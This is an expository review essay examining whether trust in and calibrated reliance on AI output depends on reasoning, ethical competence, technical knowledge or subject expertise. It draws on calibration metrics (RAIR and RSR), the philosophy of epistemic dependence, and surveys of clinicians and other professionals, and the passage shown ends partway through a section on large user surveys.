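# Trust in AI output: does it follow reasoning and ethical judgement, or technical knowledge?

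## The claim, and how trust and competence are measured

People who use AI at work have to decide how far to rely on its output, such as a draft translation, a suggested diagnosis or a ranked list of job applicants. Researchers have studied these decisions for decades, first with industrial automation and robots and more recently with diagnostic software and chatbots. Much of their work asks what makes people trust such a system, and what knowledge or skills they need to use it well. In *Interdisciplinary AI Competencies as the Foundation of Digital Transformation* (2026), Kopyto, Wachnik and Kizińska claimed, based on a case study of four professions, that trust in AI "correlates with cognitive and ethical competencies instead of with technical expertise".

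That claim can mean three things. People who reason well, or who take the ethics of a decision seriously, may trust AI more than others do, or trust it less. They may rely on AI more wisely, following it when it is right and rejecting its output when it is wrong. Or the work they produce with AI may be better. A questionnaire can measure the level of trust. To judge whether someone relied on an AI system wisely, a researcher must also know when the system was right. To judge the finished work, the researcher must grade it and compare it with what the person, or the AI, would have produced alone.

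The three readings can easily differ. For example, a radiologist may have low trust in her software and often overrule it. Her reliance is poor if she tends to do so when the software has correctly marked a tumour that she missed. But her reports may still be better than a colleague's, because she was the better radiologist to begin with.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Most later researchers use the definition of trust that John Lee and Katrina See gave in *Trust in automation* (2004). They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. In practice, this means being willing to depend on the system despite the uncertainty. Lee and See argued that trust guides people's behaviour especially when a system is too complex for anyone to understand completely, as most current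 AI systems are.

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) had participants rate four statements on a seven-point scale, including "I think I can trust the AI". The answers depend on the system and its task. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) argue that trust in AI varies with the system, the person and the context. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) let 121 participants choose among three AI advisors or decline them all. Participants declined in 12% of choices when they would only be consulting the advisor, and in 38% when the same advisors would act on their behalf. A correlation between "trust in AI" and some competence may therefore hold for one task but not for another.

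Reliance is the behaviour of adopting an AI output in one's own decision or work. Schemmer and colleagues illustrate how it differs from trust with a client who does not trust her bank adviser but still concludes that the advice is her best option. People also turn down particular suggestions from advisers they generally trust. Time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence all affect whether people follow advice, so *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) calls trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance.

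Trust and reliance are somewhat correlated. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a questionnaire about trusting and believing the system correlated at 0.425 with their tendency to follow its recommendations, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in that tendency. A trust questionnaire alone is therefore a weak predictor of whether people will follow a system's recommendations, and it doesn't measure whether they would be right to follow them.

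Over-reliance, which much of the literature calls automation bias, is adopting a wrong AI output. Under-reliance is rejecting a correct AI output in favour of one's own wrong answer. Calibrated reliance is relying on the AI when it is right and rejecting its output when it is wrong.

A person who rejects everything an AI system produces will never over-rely on it, but will also never let it correct her mistakes. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 people classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. Participants who reported more trust were more likely to switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, but also from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. The effects were small, and because participants rated their trust after the task, following the advice may have shaped the ratings rather than the reverse. Still, the pattern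 is what one would expect if trust makes people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it is right. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) treats low trust as a problem to correct. One of its experiments tests whether supporting explanations, shown when a user's trust is low, reduce under-reliance without an equal rise in over-reliance.

### Four competences, and a label that mixes them

Technical knowledge is an understanding of how AI systems are built, how they work and where they fail. It ranges from a basic grasp, such as knowing that a language model can produce a fluent sentence that is false, to the ability to train a model oneself. The level of knowledge one counts as technical matters a good deal for the claim. Kopyto and colleagues list the fundamentals of data and AI as a core competency for three of their four professions, but they call advanced technical modelling unnecessary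 for the translator and the medical researcher.

Researchers can measure technical knowledge with a test that has right answers or by asking people to rate themselves. Self-ratings ("I understand how language models work") are much easier to collect, but they also reflect people's confidence, which may not match their knowledge. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and note that researchers mostly record users' expertise with AI by self-report.

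Reasoning competence is the ability and the willingness to analyse a problem, question an answer and check it. Researchers usually measure ability and willingness separately. The Cognitive Reflection Test measures something close to ability, using questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In one question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer for the price of the ball is ten cents, but the correct answer is five. Researchers measure willingness with a questionnaire on need for cognition, a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. A person can enjoy hard problems and still get the ball question wrong. Some studies also measure metacognition, the ability to judge how likely one's own answer is to be right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measures it by asking participants to estimate how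 many of their answers were correct, then subtracting the true number from the estimate.

Ethical competence means noticing what is morally at stake in a decision, judging it well and taking responsibility for it. Tests of moral judgement mostly measure the judging. The Defining Issues Test, for example, presents people with dilemmas and scores them on which considerations they rank as most important. The scores are reasonable evidence of how someone thinks about a dilemma that a researcher has pointed out, but much weaker evidence of whether they would notice one in a stack of job applications or take responsibility for the result.

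Subject expertise is knowledge of the field in which the person uses the AI output, such as medicine or law. Years of practice are the usual measure, but a crude one, since a doctor with twenty years of experience may have seen few cases of the disease in question. A more direct measure is how often she gets the answer right without help.

Many studies measure "AI literacy", a broad term, rather than measuring reasoning, ethical judgement or technical knowledge separately. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, quote the definition in the European Union's AI Act, which covers skills, knowledge and understanding as well as awareness of AI's opportunities, risks and possible harms. Kopyto and colleagues survey several educational frameworks that are similarly broad. UNESCO's, for instance, includes the foundations of AI, ethics and a "human-centered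 mindset".

Scales with narrower names can be just as mixed. In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2025) developed a 13-item scale over six studies with 1,365 people. Its three parts roughly cover reasoning (checking AI output and its sources), interest in technical knowledge (being motivated to learn how models work and where they fail) and ethics (reflecting on the wider consequences of relying on them). People with higher scores judged more accurately what was true in a fact-checking task that used ChatGPT. This is good evidence that the scale measures something useful, but the total score alone doesn't show which part was responsible.

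Suppose an AI literacy questionnaire has three statements, each marked from 1 to 5: "I check a chatbot's answers against another source", "I know how these models are trained" and "I consider who could be harmed if I rely on this answer". A lawyer marks 5, 1 and 5. An engineer marks 3, 5 and 3. Both score 11, although their answers about technical knowledge are at opposite ends of the scale. If researchers find that the total score does or does not predict trust, they still can't tell whether technical knowledge does unless they also report the parts separately.

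### Measuring calibration

To tell whether someone relies on AI wisely, a researcher needs to know what the person would have answered without it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have participants answer each question twice, once before they see the AI's advice and once after. They then set aside every case in which the first answer and the advice agree. As von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, explain in applying the same method, nobody can tell in those cases whether the person relied on the AI or on her own judgement. The remaining cases yield two ratios, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

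$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases in which the person switches to the AI's right answer}}{\text{cases in which the person is first wrong and the AI is right}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases in which the person holds to her own right answer}}{\text{cases in which the person is first right and the AI is wrong}}$$

RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, and a perfectly calibrated person would score 1 on each. In the hotel-review experiment, participants who saw no explanations had a RAIR of 0.30 and an RSR of 0.72, meaning they kept most of their answers, whether right or wrong.

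This example shows why we use two ratios instead of counting how often people follow the AI. Suppose an AI system is right on 80 of 100 cases. A reviewer's first answer is wrong on 30 of those 80 and right on 10 of the other 20. On the remaining 10, she and the AI give the same wrong answer. Working alone, she would get 60 right. The table compares two reviewers who start from this position with two people who follow a fixed rule.

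| | Right switches (of 30) | Right holds (of 10) | All switches (of 40) | RAIR | RSR | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 24 | 8 | 26 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 82 |
| Reviewer B | 20 | 4 | 26 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 74 |
| Always defers to the AI | 30 | 0 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 80 |
| Always ignores the AI | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 60 |

Each final score is the 50 cases that the person and the AI both had right from the start, plus the cases where the person was right to switch to the AI's answer and those where they were right to keep their own. Reviewers A and B each switch in 26 of their 40 disagreements with the AI, and each ends up agreeing with it on 86 of the 100 cases. *Knowing About Knowing* calls these figures the switch fraction and the agreement fraction, and reports them alongside RAIR and RSR. Both fractions are the same for A and B, but their final scores differ by eight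 points.

Schemmer and colleagues also give the condition under which a person improves on the AI alone. By holding out, she saves some answers that the AI would have got wrong and loses some that it would have got right, and the savings have to be larger:

$$\text{RSR} \times 10 > (1 - \text{RAIR}) \times 30$$

For reviewer A that is 8 against 6, so she scores two points higher than the AI. For reviewer B it is 4 against 10, so she scores six points lower than if she had accepted all the AI's output without reading it, though 14 points higher than she would have scored alone. The most distrustful person in the table has a perfect RSR and the lowest score.

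The inequality also shows that the quality of the work and calibration can diverge. In this example, raising RAIR by 0.1 adds three points, while raising RSR by 0.1 adds one, because the AI is right where the reviewer is wrong more often than the reverse. When an AI system is usually right, people can improve their results just by following it more, without getting better at telling its good answers from its bad ones.

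Schoeffer and colleagues consider an AI system that is right 70% of the time. If a person follows 70% of its recommendations, her final accuracy can be anything from 40% to 100%, depending on which ones she overrides. If she overrides at random, her expected accuracy is 58%. If she follows every recommendation, her accuracy is 70%, but she hasn't detected any of the system's errors.

Something like this seems to have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). Adding explanations to the AI's advice raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants rejected wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). The paper warns against reading the gain as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

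Studies also define over-reliance differently. Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of their 22 experiments use the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. Another 10 use an older definition, which counts anyone who ends up with the AI's wrong answer as over-relying. By the older count, reviewer A over-relies on 12 of the AI's 20 errors, including 10 where she had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. By the newer count, which excludes those cases, she over-relies on 2 of 10. A reader who compares over-reliance rates from two experiments without checking which definition each uses can be badly misled.

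A deeper objection is that a low score may not be the person's fault. Schemmer and colleagues accept that some AI errors follow no pattern a person could learn to recognise. If all errors were like that, it would be sensible to go with whichever was better on average, oneself or the AI, and a person who deferred every time for that reason would have an RSR of zero. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a formal statistical basis, and proposes separating how often people follow the AI from how well they can tell its good advice from its bad. Crediting calibrated reliance to reasoning, ethics or technical knowledge requires that separation, because no competence helps a person detect errors that have no recognisable pattern.

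The method also suits some kinds of work better than others. Schoeffer and colleagues observe that many decisions outside the laboratory involve no independent human answer before the AI gives its own. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that asking for one may itself change behaviour, by reducing over-reliance or by anchoring people to their first thought. Participants are also seldom professionals. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, they were lay users or crowd workers, often with no particular expertise in the task.

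## Why each kind of competence might matter

People often consult an AI system because they have no answer of their own to compare with its output. Long before chatbots existed, philosophers studied a similar case, in which a layperson has to decide whether to believe an expert. Much of the argument for reasoning and moral judgement as guides to trust comes from their work. The argument for technical knowledge comes mainly from research on automation.

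### Depending on someone you cannot check

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that a person can rationally believe something without any of the evidence for it if she has good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons to believe it. For example, a patient who has never read a medical study can rationally accept a cardiologist's diagnosis if she has good reason to think that the cardiologist knows the field.

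But she is in a weak position to question it. She hasn't done the research and may lack the training or talent to do it. She can't judge how strong the evidence is and may not even understand it. Hardwig concluded that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational, because a layperson who always did so would have cruder and less reliable beliefs. She can ask other doctors about the cardiologist, but then she depends on them instead.

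A layperson can reasonably ask whether a cardiologist is honest. Hardwig allowed laypeople to refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more to a layperson than to another cardiologist, who can test the argument no matter who makes it.

Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors, who measured about 300,000 events to isolate the 47 they were looking for. Many of them would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig argued that scientists therefore have to trust each other's character. Kappel explains in *Believing on Trust* (2014) that Hardwig doubted self-interest would keep researchers honest, because colleagues catch cheats too rarely and deal with each other too few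 times.

Much of this applies to AI. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar area of law has all the patient's handicaps. The part about character is harder to apply, but Kappel offers an account of trust that doesn't require the source to have character or motives. He treats trust as a disposition to believe what a source conveys, and argues that it can produce knowledge if the person discriminates between sources and responds to signs that something is wrong. This is close to a description of calibrated reliance, and the competence belongs to the person deciding what to believe.

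### Evidence open to a novice

Hardwig said little about how a layperson might choose between experts who disagree. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) listed five kinds of evidence a layperson could use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and appraisals, signs of bias, and the experts' track records.

A novice usually can't assess the technical premises of an argument, but she may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts that as some evidence that the first expert knows more. He is much warier of quick, smooth replies, because practised debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing more. Smoothness is an even worse guide with a chatbot, which can be fluent about almost anything.

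Agreement is useful only if the sources are at least partly independent. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which new evidence should change a person's confidence. Let $H$ be a claim, $X$ the event that one source asserts it, and $Y$ the event that a second source does too. The novice should multiply her odds on $H$ by:

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

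The first fraction measures how strongly the first source's statement supports the claim. The second measures how much the other source's agreement adds. If the second source is just as likely to agree with the first when the claim is false as when it is true, the second fraction equals 1 and the agreement adds nothing. Goldman gives the example of a guru with devoted followers, where the number of followers is no reason to believe him.

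Suppose a chatbot affirms 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. A lawyer who thought a claim as likely true as false should be 75% confident in it if the chatbot affirms it. If a second, independent source with the same accuracy agrees, she should be 90% confident. If the second source is another chatbot that always repeats the first one's answers, she should stay at 75%. She can work out by reasoning that independence matters, but she needs some technical knowledge to tell whether two chatbots are likely to make the same mistakes, such as whether their developers trained them on much the same text.

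Goldman cites a comparison of published studies on new cancer drugs to show how much interests can matter. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A hospital has the same reason to be cautious about a vendor's accuracy figures for its own diagnostic software, whether or not the software itself can have interests.

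Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether the prediction was right. A novice can therefore check old predictions without becoming an astronomer. A radiology department can do the same with software by comparing the tumours it marked with later biopsies. It is harder to decide whether past cases resemble the present one. A good record on common tumours is weak evidence about rare ones, and a developer may have changed the software since. Judging this takes subject expertise or technical knowledge, so Goldman's novice needs more than general reasoning.

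### Vigilance and the motive to check

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, a psychological account, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that people have mental mechanisms that guard against being misinformed, and that these support trust instead of undermining it. They compare this to walking through a crowd, where pedestrians trust each other not to collide while still paying some attention to where the others are going. On this view, vigilance is the opposite of blind trust, and someone can be both trusting and vigilant.

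A reliable informant must be competent and willing to share what she knows. Sperber and colleagues regard dishonesty as the bigger danger, because other people are wrong about as often as we are but don't always share our interests. Sperber later defended the theory in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* (2013), arguing that liars risk their reputations when listeners are alert. A chatbot has no obvious counterpart to that deterrent during a conversation, although the company that sells it has a reputation to lose.

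People can be vigilant about the source of a claim or about its content. Vigilance towards content carries over easily to AI, since readers can check a contract for contradictions whoever or whatever drafted it. Vigilance towards the source loses some of its usual cues, such as faces and tone of voice, but these were never very reliable. Sperber and colleagues cite research showing that even trained people struggle to detect lies from a speaker's behaviour.

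Vigilance also takes effort that people don't always make. In an experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, participants read statements about the meaning of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When the researchers distracted them during the signal, participants tended to remember false statements as true. Gilbert concluded that people first accept what they hear and question it afterwards. Sperber and colleagues object that the participants had no reason to care about Monishnas. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov later used statements that would have consequences if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and participants no longer accepted them automatically.

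That result suggests a role for ethical competence. A recruiter who notices that an applicant could lose a job because of a wrong ranking has more reason to examine the ranking than a colleague who sees only a list to get through. But the experiment showed only that people process a falsehood differently when it has consequences. It didn't test moral concern, so it leaves open whether harm to a stranger has the same effect.

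### Can anyone trust a machine?

If trust partly means confidence in someone's character, it may be a mistake to speak of trusting AI, as *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues. On Ryan's account, a person who trusts someone else to do something is confident that they will do it, believes they are competent and is vulnerable if they fail. AI can satisfy all three conditions. But the person would also feel betrayed if she were let down, because she expected the other to act out of goodwill or a sense of obligation. Someone whose lift breaks down feels disappointed, but it would be odd for her to feel betrayed.

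Ryan illustrates the difference between trust and reliance with a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women may predict his behaviour accurately and plan around it, but they don't trust him. Ryan thinks people similarly rely on AI rather than trust it, as he says it has no feelings and can't bear responsibility for what it does. He uses "reliance" for an expectation as well as for behaviour, so the term covers much of what researchers record as trust in questionnaires.

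Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) agree in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* that AI lacks emotions and accountability, but reply that people respond to it socially anyway. For instance, people apply gender stereotypes to computers with male or female voices. People therefore tend to see AI as something that can deserve trust, and Li and colleagues think research on trust between people can help explain how they come to trust it.

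This is a convincing account of how people behave, but it doesn't refute Ryan, because someone can feel betrayed by a chatbot that hasn't betrayed her. Ryan had already considered a similar proposal by the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, that people can have "quasi trust" in machines that seem like social beings. Ryan accepts that people have such attitudes but calls them misplaced.

What a user should treat as evidence matters more to the question of competence than who is right about the word "trust". If Ryan is right, a chatbot's record of correct answers can be a reason to believe it, but its apparent sincerity is not. It still makes sense to judge the character of the people and companies that build and deploy the system. Ryan says, for example, that eBay buyers rely on the algorithms but trust the company. He also fears that calling the software trustworthy will let its makers escape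 responsibility. Ethical competence might then involve asking who will be held responsible for an error, which need not make anyone trust AI more.

Ryan limited his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, and set aside general AI as speculative. Current chatbots don't fit this division well, since one system can draft a contract and interpret a blood test. His conclusion would still hold for them if they also have no feelings and can't be responsible, but that claim now needs its own argument.

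### A working picture of how the system fails

The case for technical knowledge starts from what AI systems can do rather than what they might intend. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See discuss the misuse and disuse of automation, which correspond roughly to over-reliance and under-reliance. The remedy is to calibrate trust. Kraus et al. (2019), crediting Muir (1987), write in *The More You Know* that trust is calibrated when it corresponds exactly to a system's capabilities and performance.

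Haritz and colleagues argue that people can't achieve this without a reasonably accurate mental model of what the system can do, when it is likely to succeed and where it fails. Without one, people fall back on prior attitudes or superficial cues. A lawyer who knows that chatbots sometimes invent court cases will look up the citations in a draft before checking its grammar. A colleague who thinks of the chatbot as a search engine may check the grammar first.

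This is a much weaker requirement than being able to build a model, and it is compatible with Lee and See's view that trust guides people when they can't fully understand something. Haritz and colleagues argue for teaching people how AI works, citing other researchers' findings, but they did not test whether students who learn this way rely on AI more wisely.

A serious objection is that knowing how a language model works rarely tells anyone whether a particular answer is wrong. An engineer may know exactly how a model generates text one piece at a time, and that this can produce a false citation, but she still has to look the case up, just as the lawyer does. Li and colleagues note that, with current AI generally, even specialists can find it hard to follow the route from huge amounts of data to a specific output.

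The objection is correct for single answers, but most people who use AI at work deal with many outputs and can't check them all thoroughly. General knowledge of where a system fails may help them decide which outputs to check, even if they can't use it to predict what they will find.

### How errors get through

A simple model makes it easier to see what each competence could contribute. To catch an error, a person has to check the output that contains it and then recognise that it is wrong:

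$$\text{errors caught} = \text{errors} \times \text{share of errors checked} \times \text{chance of detection when checked}$$

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of which contain an error. The numbers in the table are illustrative and don't come from any study.

| How the person checks | Outputs checked | Errors among them | Chance of detection | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
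| A random 30% | 300 | 30 | 80% | 24 | 76 |
| The same effort, aimed at likely errors | 300 | 70 | 80% | 56 | 44 |
| A random 80% | 800 | 80 | 80% | 64 | 36 |
| A random 80%, with poor detection | 800 | 80 | 30% | 24 | 76 |

Technical knowledge would help a person choose which outputs to check. In the second row, the person checks no more outputs than in the first but catches more than twice as many errors, because she knows where they tend to be. She doesn't need to be any better at recognising a mistake. Technical knowledge could therefore be valuable even though it seldom settles whether a given answer is right.

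Ethical competence would motivate people to check AI output. Someone who takes responsibility for the result might check 800 outputs when a less concerned colleague stops at 300. If both are good at detecting errors, she would catch 64 and the colleague 24. If she is poor at detecting them, she would catch only 24, the same number as the colleague who checked 300 outputs at random and knew what to look for.

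Reasoning and subject expertise would both make a person more likely to detect errors in AI output. Reasoning should help most with errors visible in the output itself, such as a total that doesn't match the figures above it. A person needs to know medicine or look up the correct dose to notice that a plausible drug dose is too high for a child.

These roles overlap in practice. Subject expertise can also help a person decide what to check, since an experienced translator knows which phrases are easy to get wrong. A person who enjoys difficult problems may check more without any moral motive. Ethical competence may also change which errors a person catches. If ten of the 100 errors could injure a patient, a doctor who checks those outputs first may prevent a great deal of harm while catching fewer errors in total. A study that counts all errors equally would not measure this benefit, and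 might even score her work as a failure.

The model also leaves out false alarms. Of the 300 outputs a person checks at random, 270 are correct. If she rejects a tenth of those, she throws away 27 good outputs to catch 24 bad ones. Together, RAIR and RSR measure both kinds of mistake.

### What each view predicts

Technical knowledge might help people match their trust to a system's reliability without making them more or less trusting overall. Suppose one system is right 95% of the time and another 60%. People who know little about AI might give both a trust score of 5 out of 7, while people who know more give the first a 6 and the second a 4. Both groups average 5, so technical knowledge would show no correlation with the overall level of trust, even though only the second group could tell which system was better. So even if Kopyto and colleagues are right about what trust correlates with,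 technical knowledge may still help people rely on AI wisely.

Technical knowledge should help people choose what to check when errors cluster in recognisable places and there is too little time to check everything. It can't guide that choice if errors are random, and no choice is needed if time is unlimited. A person in the model who checks all 1,000 outputs catches 80 errors in any order. Many experiments have participants consider every item, which leaves little room for the main advantage that technical knowledge is supposed to give. A null result in such an experiment would be evidence against the idea that technical knowledge improves detection, but much weaker evidence about whether it helps people choose what to check.

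Ethical competence should matter most where checking is optional and tedious, and where someone else will suffer from the mistake. The prediction is that people with more of it will open more sources and spend longer on consequential cases, but find no more errors per check. This is hard to test with the usual laboratory task, because the researcher decides what participants look at and a wrong answer costs them a few pence at most. A finding that ethically minded people trust AI more would not support the prediction, because greater trust could just as easily lead them to check less.

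If reasoning helps people detect errors, those who reason well should reject more wrong answers even when everyone examines the same outputs, especially when the fault is visible without specialist knowledge. If instead subject expertise mostly explains who detects errors, the apparent benefit of reasoning should shrink once researchers account for how well each person does the task alone, and it should be small for errors that only a doctor or a lawyer would recognise.

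The benefit of each competence should also depend on the others. In the model, raising the chance of detection from 30% to 80% catches 40 more errors if the person checks a random 80% of the outputs, but only 15 more if she checks a random 30%. Two sound studies of the same training course could therefore report quite different benefits if people in one study checked outputs more often.

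## What professionals say in interviews and surveys

Kopyto and colleagues studied which competences people need to use AI responsibly and effectively at work. They chose four professions to represent different uses of AI: translator, medical researcher, HR director and owner of a small or medium-sized business. They analysed reports, interviewed experts and observed how people used AI, then drew up a table of competences for each profession.

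Translators said that AI made them more productive, but that they still had to reason about context and meaning themselves. Physicians said it helped with diagnosis but didn't replace expert judgement. HR directors put AI ethics, legal compliance and transparency first, while business owners stressed a strategic understanding of AI. All four groups emphasised ethical responsibility, including keeping humans in charge, protecting data and preventing bias.

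### Why "correlates" is too strong

Kopyto and colleagues found which competences professionals consider important. Showing that trust correlates with a competence requires measuring both in the same people, and they report no measure of trust, no competence scores and no correlation coefficient. Professionals who value a competence don't necessarily trust AI more. An HR director, for example, may value ethics highly because she doesn't trust the software that ranks her applicants.

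The words "instead of with technical expertise" require still more evidence, because they compare competences with one another. One way to test them would be to estimate an equation like this one across many people:

$$\text{trust} = a + b_1(\text{reasoning}) + b_2(\text{ethics}) + b_3(\text{technical knowledge}) + \text{error}$$

The claim would be right if $b_1$ and $b_2$ were clearly different from zero and $b_3$ was close to it. A small sample can't show that $b_3$ is close to zero, because researchers could fail to detect a large $b_3$. With 20 people, even a simple correlation has to exceed 0.44 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and with four people it has to exceed 0.95. Kopyto and colleagues don't say how many people they interviewed. They acknowledge that the sample was small and the results can't be generalised, and they call for quantitative research.

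Kopyto and colleagues' own table also weakens the contrast with technical expertise. They rule out only advanced technical skills, and their core competences include knowledge of AI technologies for the translator and an understanding of AI's limitations for the medical researcher. For the business owner, they list "minimizing AI hallucinations" (false statements presented as fact in a language model's output) under ethical and regulatory competences, though it is hard to see how anyone could do this without knowing something about when models produce such statements. Just before their claim about trust, they even say that AI's role in professional work is increasingly tied to understanding its mechanisms.

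The evidence about reasoning is not entirely consistent either. The paper reports that respondents in all four professions ranked critical thinking as the most valuable practical competence, but its table lists it only for the translator and the medical researcher, and the HR directors had named ethics, compliance and transparency as the most indispensable. A fair reading is that these professionals value interpretation and judgement more than the ability to build models. That is believable and would be useful for designing a training course, but it offers little evidence about what makes people trust AI.

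### Accuracy comes first

When health care professionals discuss trust in AI directly, they mostly talk about whether it gets things right. For *The Challenges of AI Applications in Health Care* (2026), Qiu, Li and colleagues interviewed 23 people in late 2025 who had used AI at work in China, including nine physicians and ten nurses. They concluded that accuracy was the core precondition for trust. One interviewee trusted AI less after it returned inaccurate citations in a literature search. Another trusted it completely with simple tasks but less with complex ones, especially academic questions, because it might hallucinate.

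The next factor in trust was the risk of the task. Interviewees tolerated errors in low-risk work but found it hard to trust AI with a diagnosis. Several said they checked its answers against a database of published research, and one said they would follow the textbook whenever it disagreed with the AI.

In both accounts, trust depended on how well the system performed, and the interviewee's competence helped them judge that. The interviewee who found bad citations had to check the sources. The one who expected hallucinations on academic questions used basic technical knowledge to decide where to be careful. The accounts therefore don't fit a simple contrast between reasoning and technical knowledge.

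Swedish breast radiologists gave similar answers in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. For *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, Högberg, Larsson and Lång (2024) surveyed the 105 members of the Swedish Society of Breast Imaging, and 47 replied. Just over half (53%) would trust AI assessments of mammograms to a high or somewhat high degree. Radiologists commented that their trust depended on the system and on how difficult the breast tissue was to read. Some wanted to test the software on their own images first, which would give them the kind of track record that Goldman recommends novices use.

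Högberg and colleagues also asked the radiologists what information would help them decide how far to trust a system. About 77% said details of the training data would help to a high or somewhat high degree, and 74% said the same about knowing what in the image had produced the risk score. Only 36% said so about the underlying code or algorithms. All of this is technical information, but far more of the radiologists valued the kinds that bear on where the system might fail. Studies of whether "technical expertise" matters could therefore get opposite answers depending on which kind they measure.

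Two larger surveys also suggest that trust depends heavily on how people see the system. *Warmth, Competence, and the Determinants of Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined 19 possible influences on trust among 2,187 people in China. Features of the AI affected trust more than features of the user or the situation, and the AI's warmth and competence mattered most. Rehman's *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea, mostly recruited through universities and professional networks. Users' trust was more strongly associated with how accurate they believed the system to be (β = 0.49) than with how well they felt they understood it (β = 0.39). The standardised coefficient, β, is the difference in trust, in standard deviations, when the other measure is one standard deviation higher and the remaining factors in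 the model are equal.

Believing that a system is accurate is so close to trusting it that a strong association between the two is unsurprising. Rehman's result does not rule out that understanding matters too. A study of how users' competence affects their trust would need to separate that effect from the effect of the system they use.

### More experience, less trust

Qiu and colleagues report that staff with longer service and more senior titles trusted AI less. They interviewed only 23 people and ran no statistical test, so the finding is tentative, but a survey of autism specialists found the same pattern.

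*Factors Associated With Professionals' Context-Specific Trust in AI-Based Screening* (Ohmoto, Terada and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 55 professionals in Japan whose main job was to assess children for autism. They included psychologists, therapists, nurses and a few physicians. Each watched two short videos of a child drawing an upside-down triangle on a tablet, alongside graphs of the pen's movements and the AI system's verdict of low or high risk. The researchers had chosen ambiguous cases. Participants gave their own verdict, rated their confidence in it and rated their trust in the AI's decision from 1 to 7.

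Trust was 0.046 points lower for each additional year of professional experience and 0.171 points lower for each additional year of education that participants had needed to qualify. The second figure refers to education for their profession, not training in AI. For example, trust would be about half a point lower in a profession that requires six years of study than in one that requires three.

Because the model also included age, its figure for experience compares people of the same age who have worked in the field for different lengths of time. Among them, ten more years of experience lowers predicted trust by 0.46 points. But people usually get older as they gain experience, and ten more years of age raises predicted trust by 0.24 points, though this estimate is uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. The model therefore predicts that a professional who is ten years older and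 has ten more years of experience would be only about 0.2 points less trusting.

Participants who regularly used AI applications trusted the system 0.27 points less than those who rarely or never did, but this estimate was too imprecise to establish whether regular users trusted it less or more. The survey did not test what participants knew about AI, so it provides evidence about experience and professional education, but very little about technical knowledge.

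One result seems to go the other way. Participants who were more confident in their own verdict trusted the AI more, by 0.30 points for each point of confidence. Ohmoto and colleagues suggest that confident people may be more willing to align themselves with the system. A simpler explanation is that agreeing with the AI may have raised both confidence and trust, since participants saw its verdict while forming their own. The model did not include whether the two verdicts agreed, so it can't separate these explanations.

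Högberg and colleagues found no clear relation between trust and any kind of competence among the Swedish radiologists. Trust had a correlation of −0.11 with self-rated AI literacy, −0.01 with self-rated technical literacy at work and −0.05 with experience of using AI. Of the surveys, this one comes closest to supporting the claim that trust has nothing to do with technical expertise. But it had only 47 respondents, and the 95% confidence interval for AI literacy runs from −0.39 to 0.19, so the true relation could be fairly strong and negative, weak and positive, or absent.

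### More confidence, more trust

Large surveys of users and employees tend to find the opposite of what Ohmoto and colleagues found. Lāma and Lastovska (2025), in *AI competence and sentiment*, surveyed 1,713 people in Latvia in the summer of 2024, 1,559 of them in the public sector. Those who rated their AI competence higher trusted AI-generated information more. The rank correlation was 0.36, the strongest between trust and a self-rated competence in any of these surveys.

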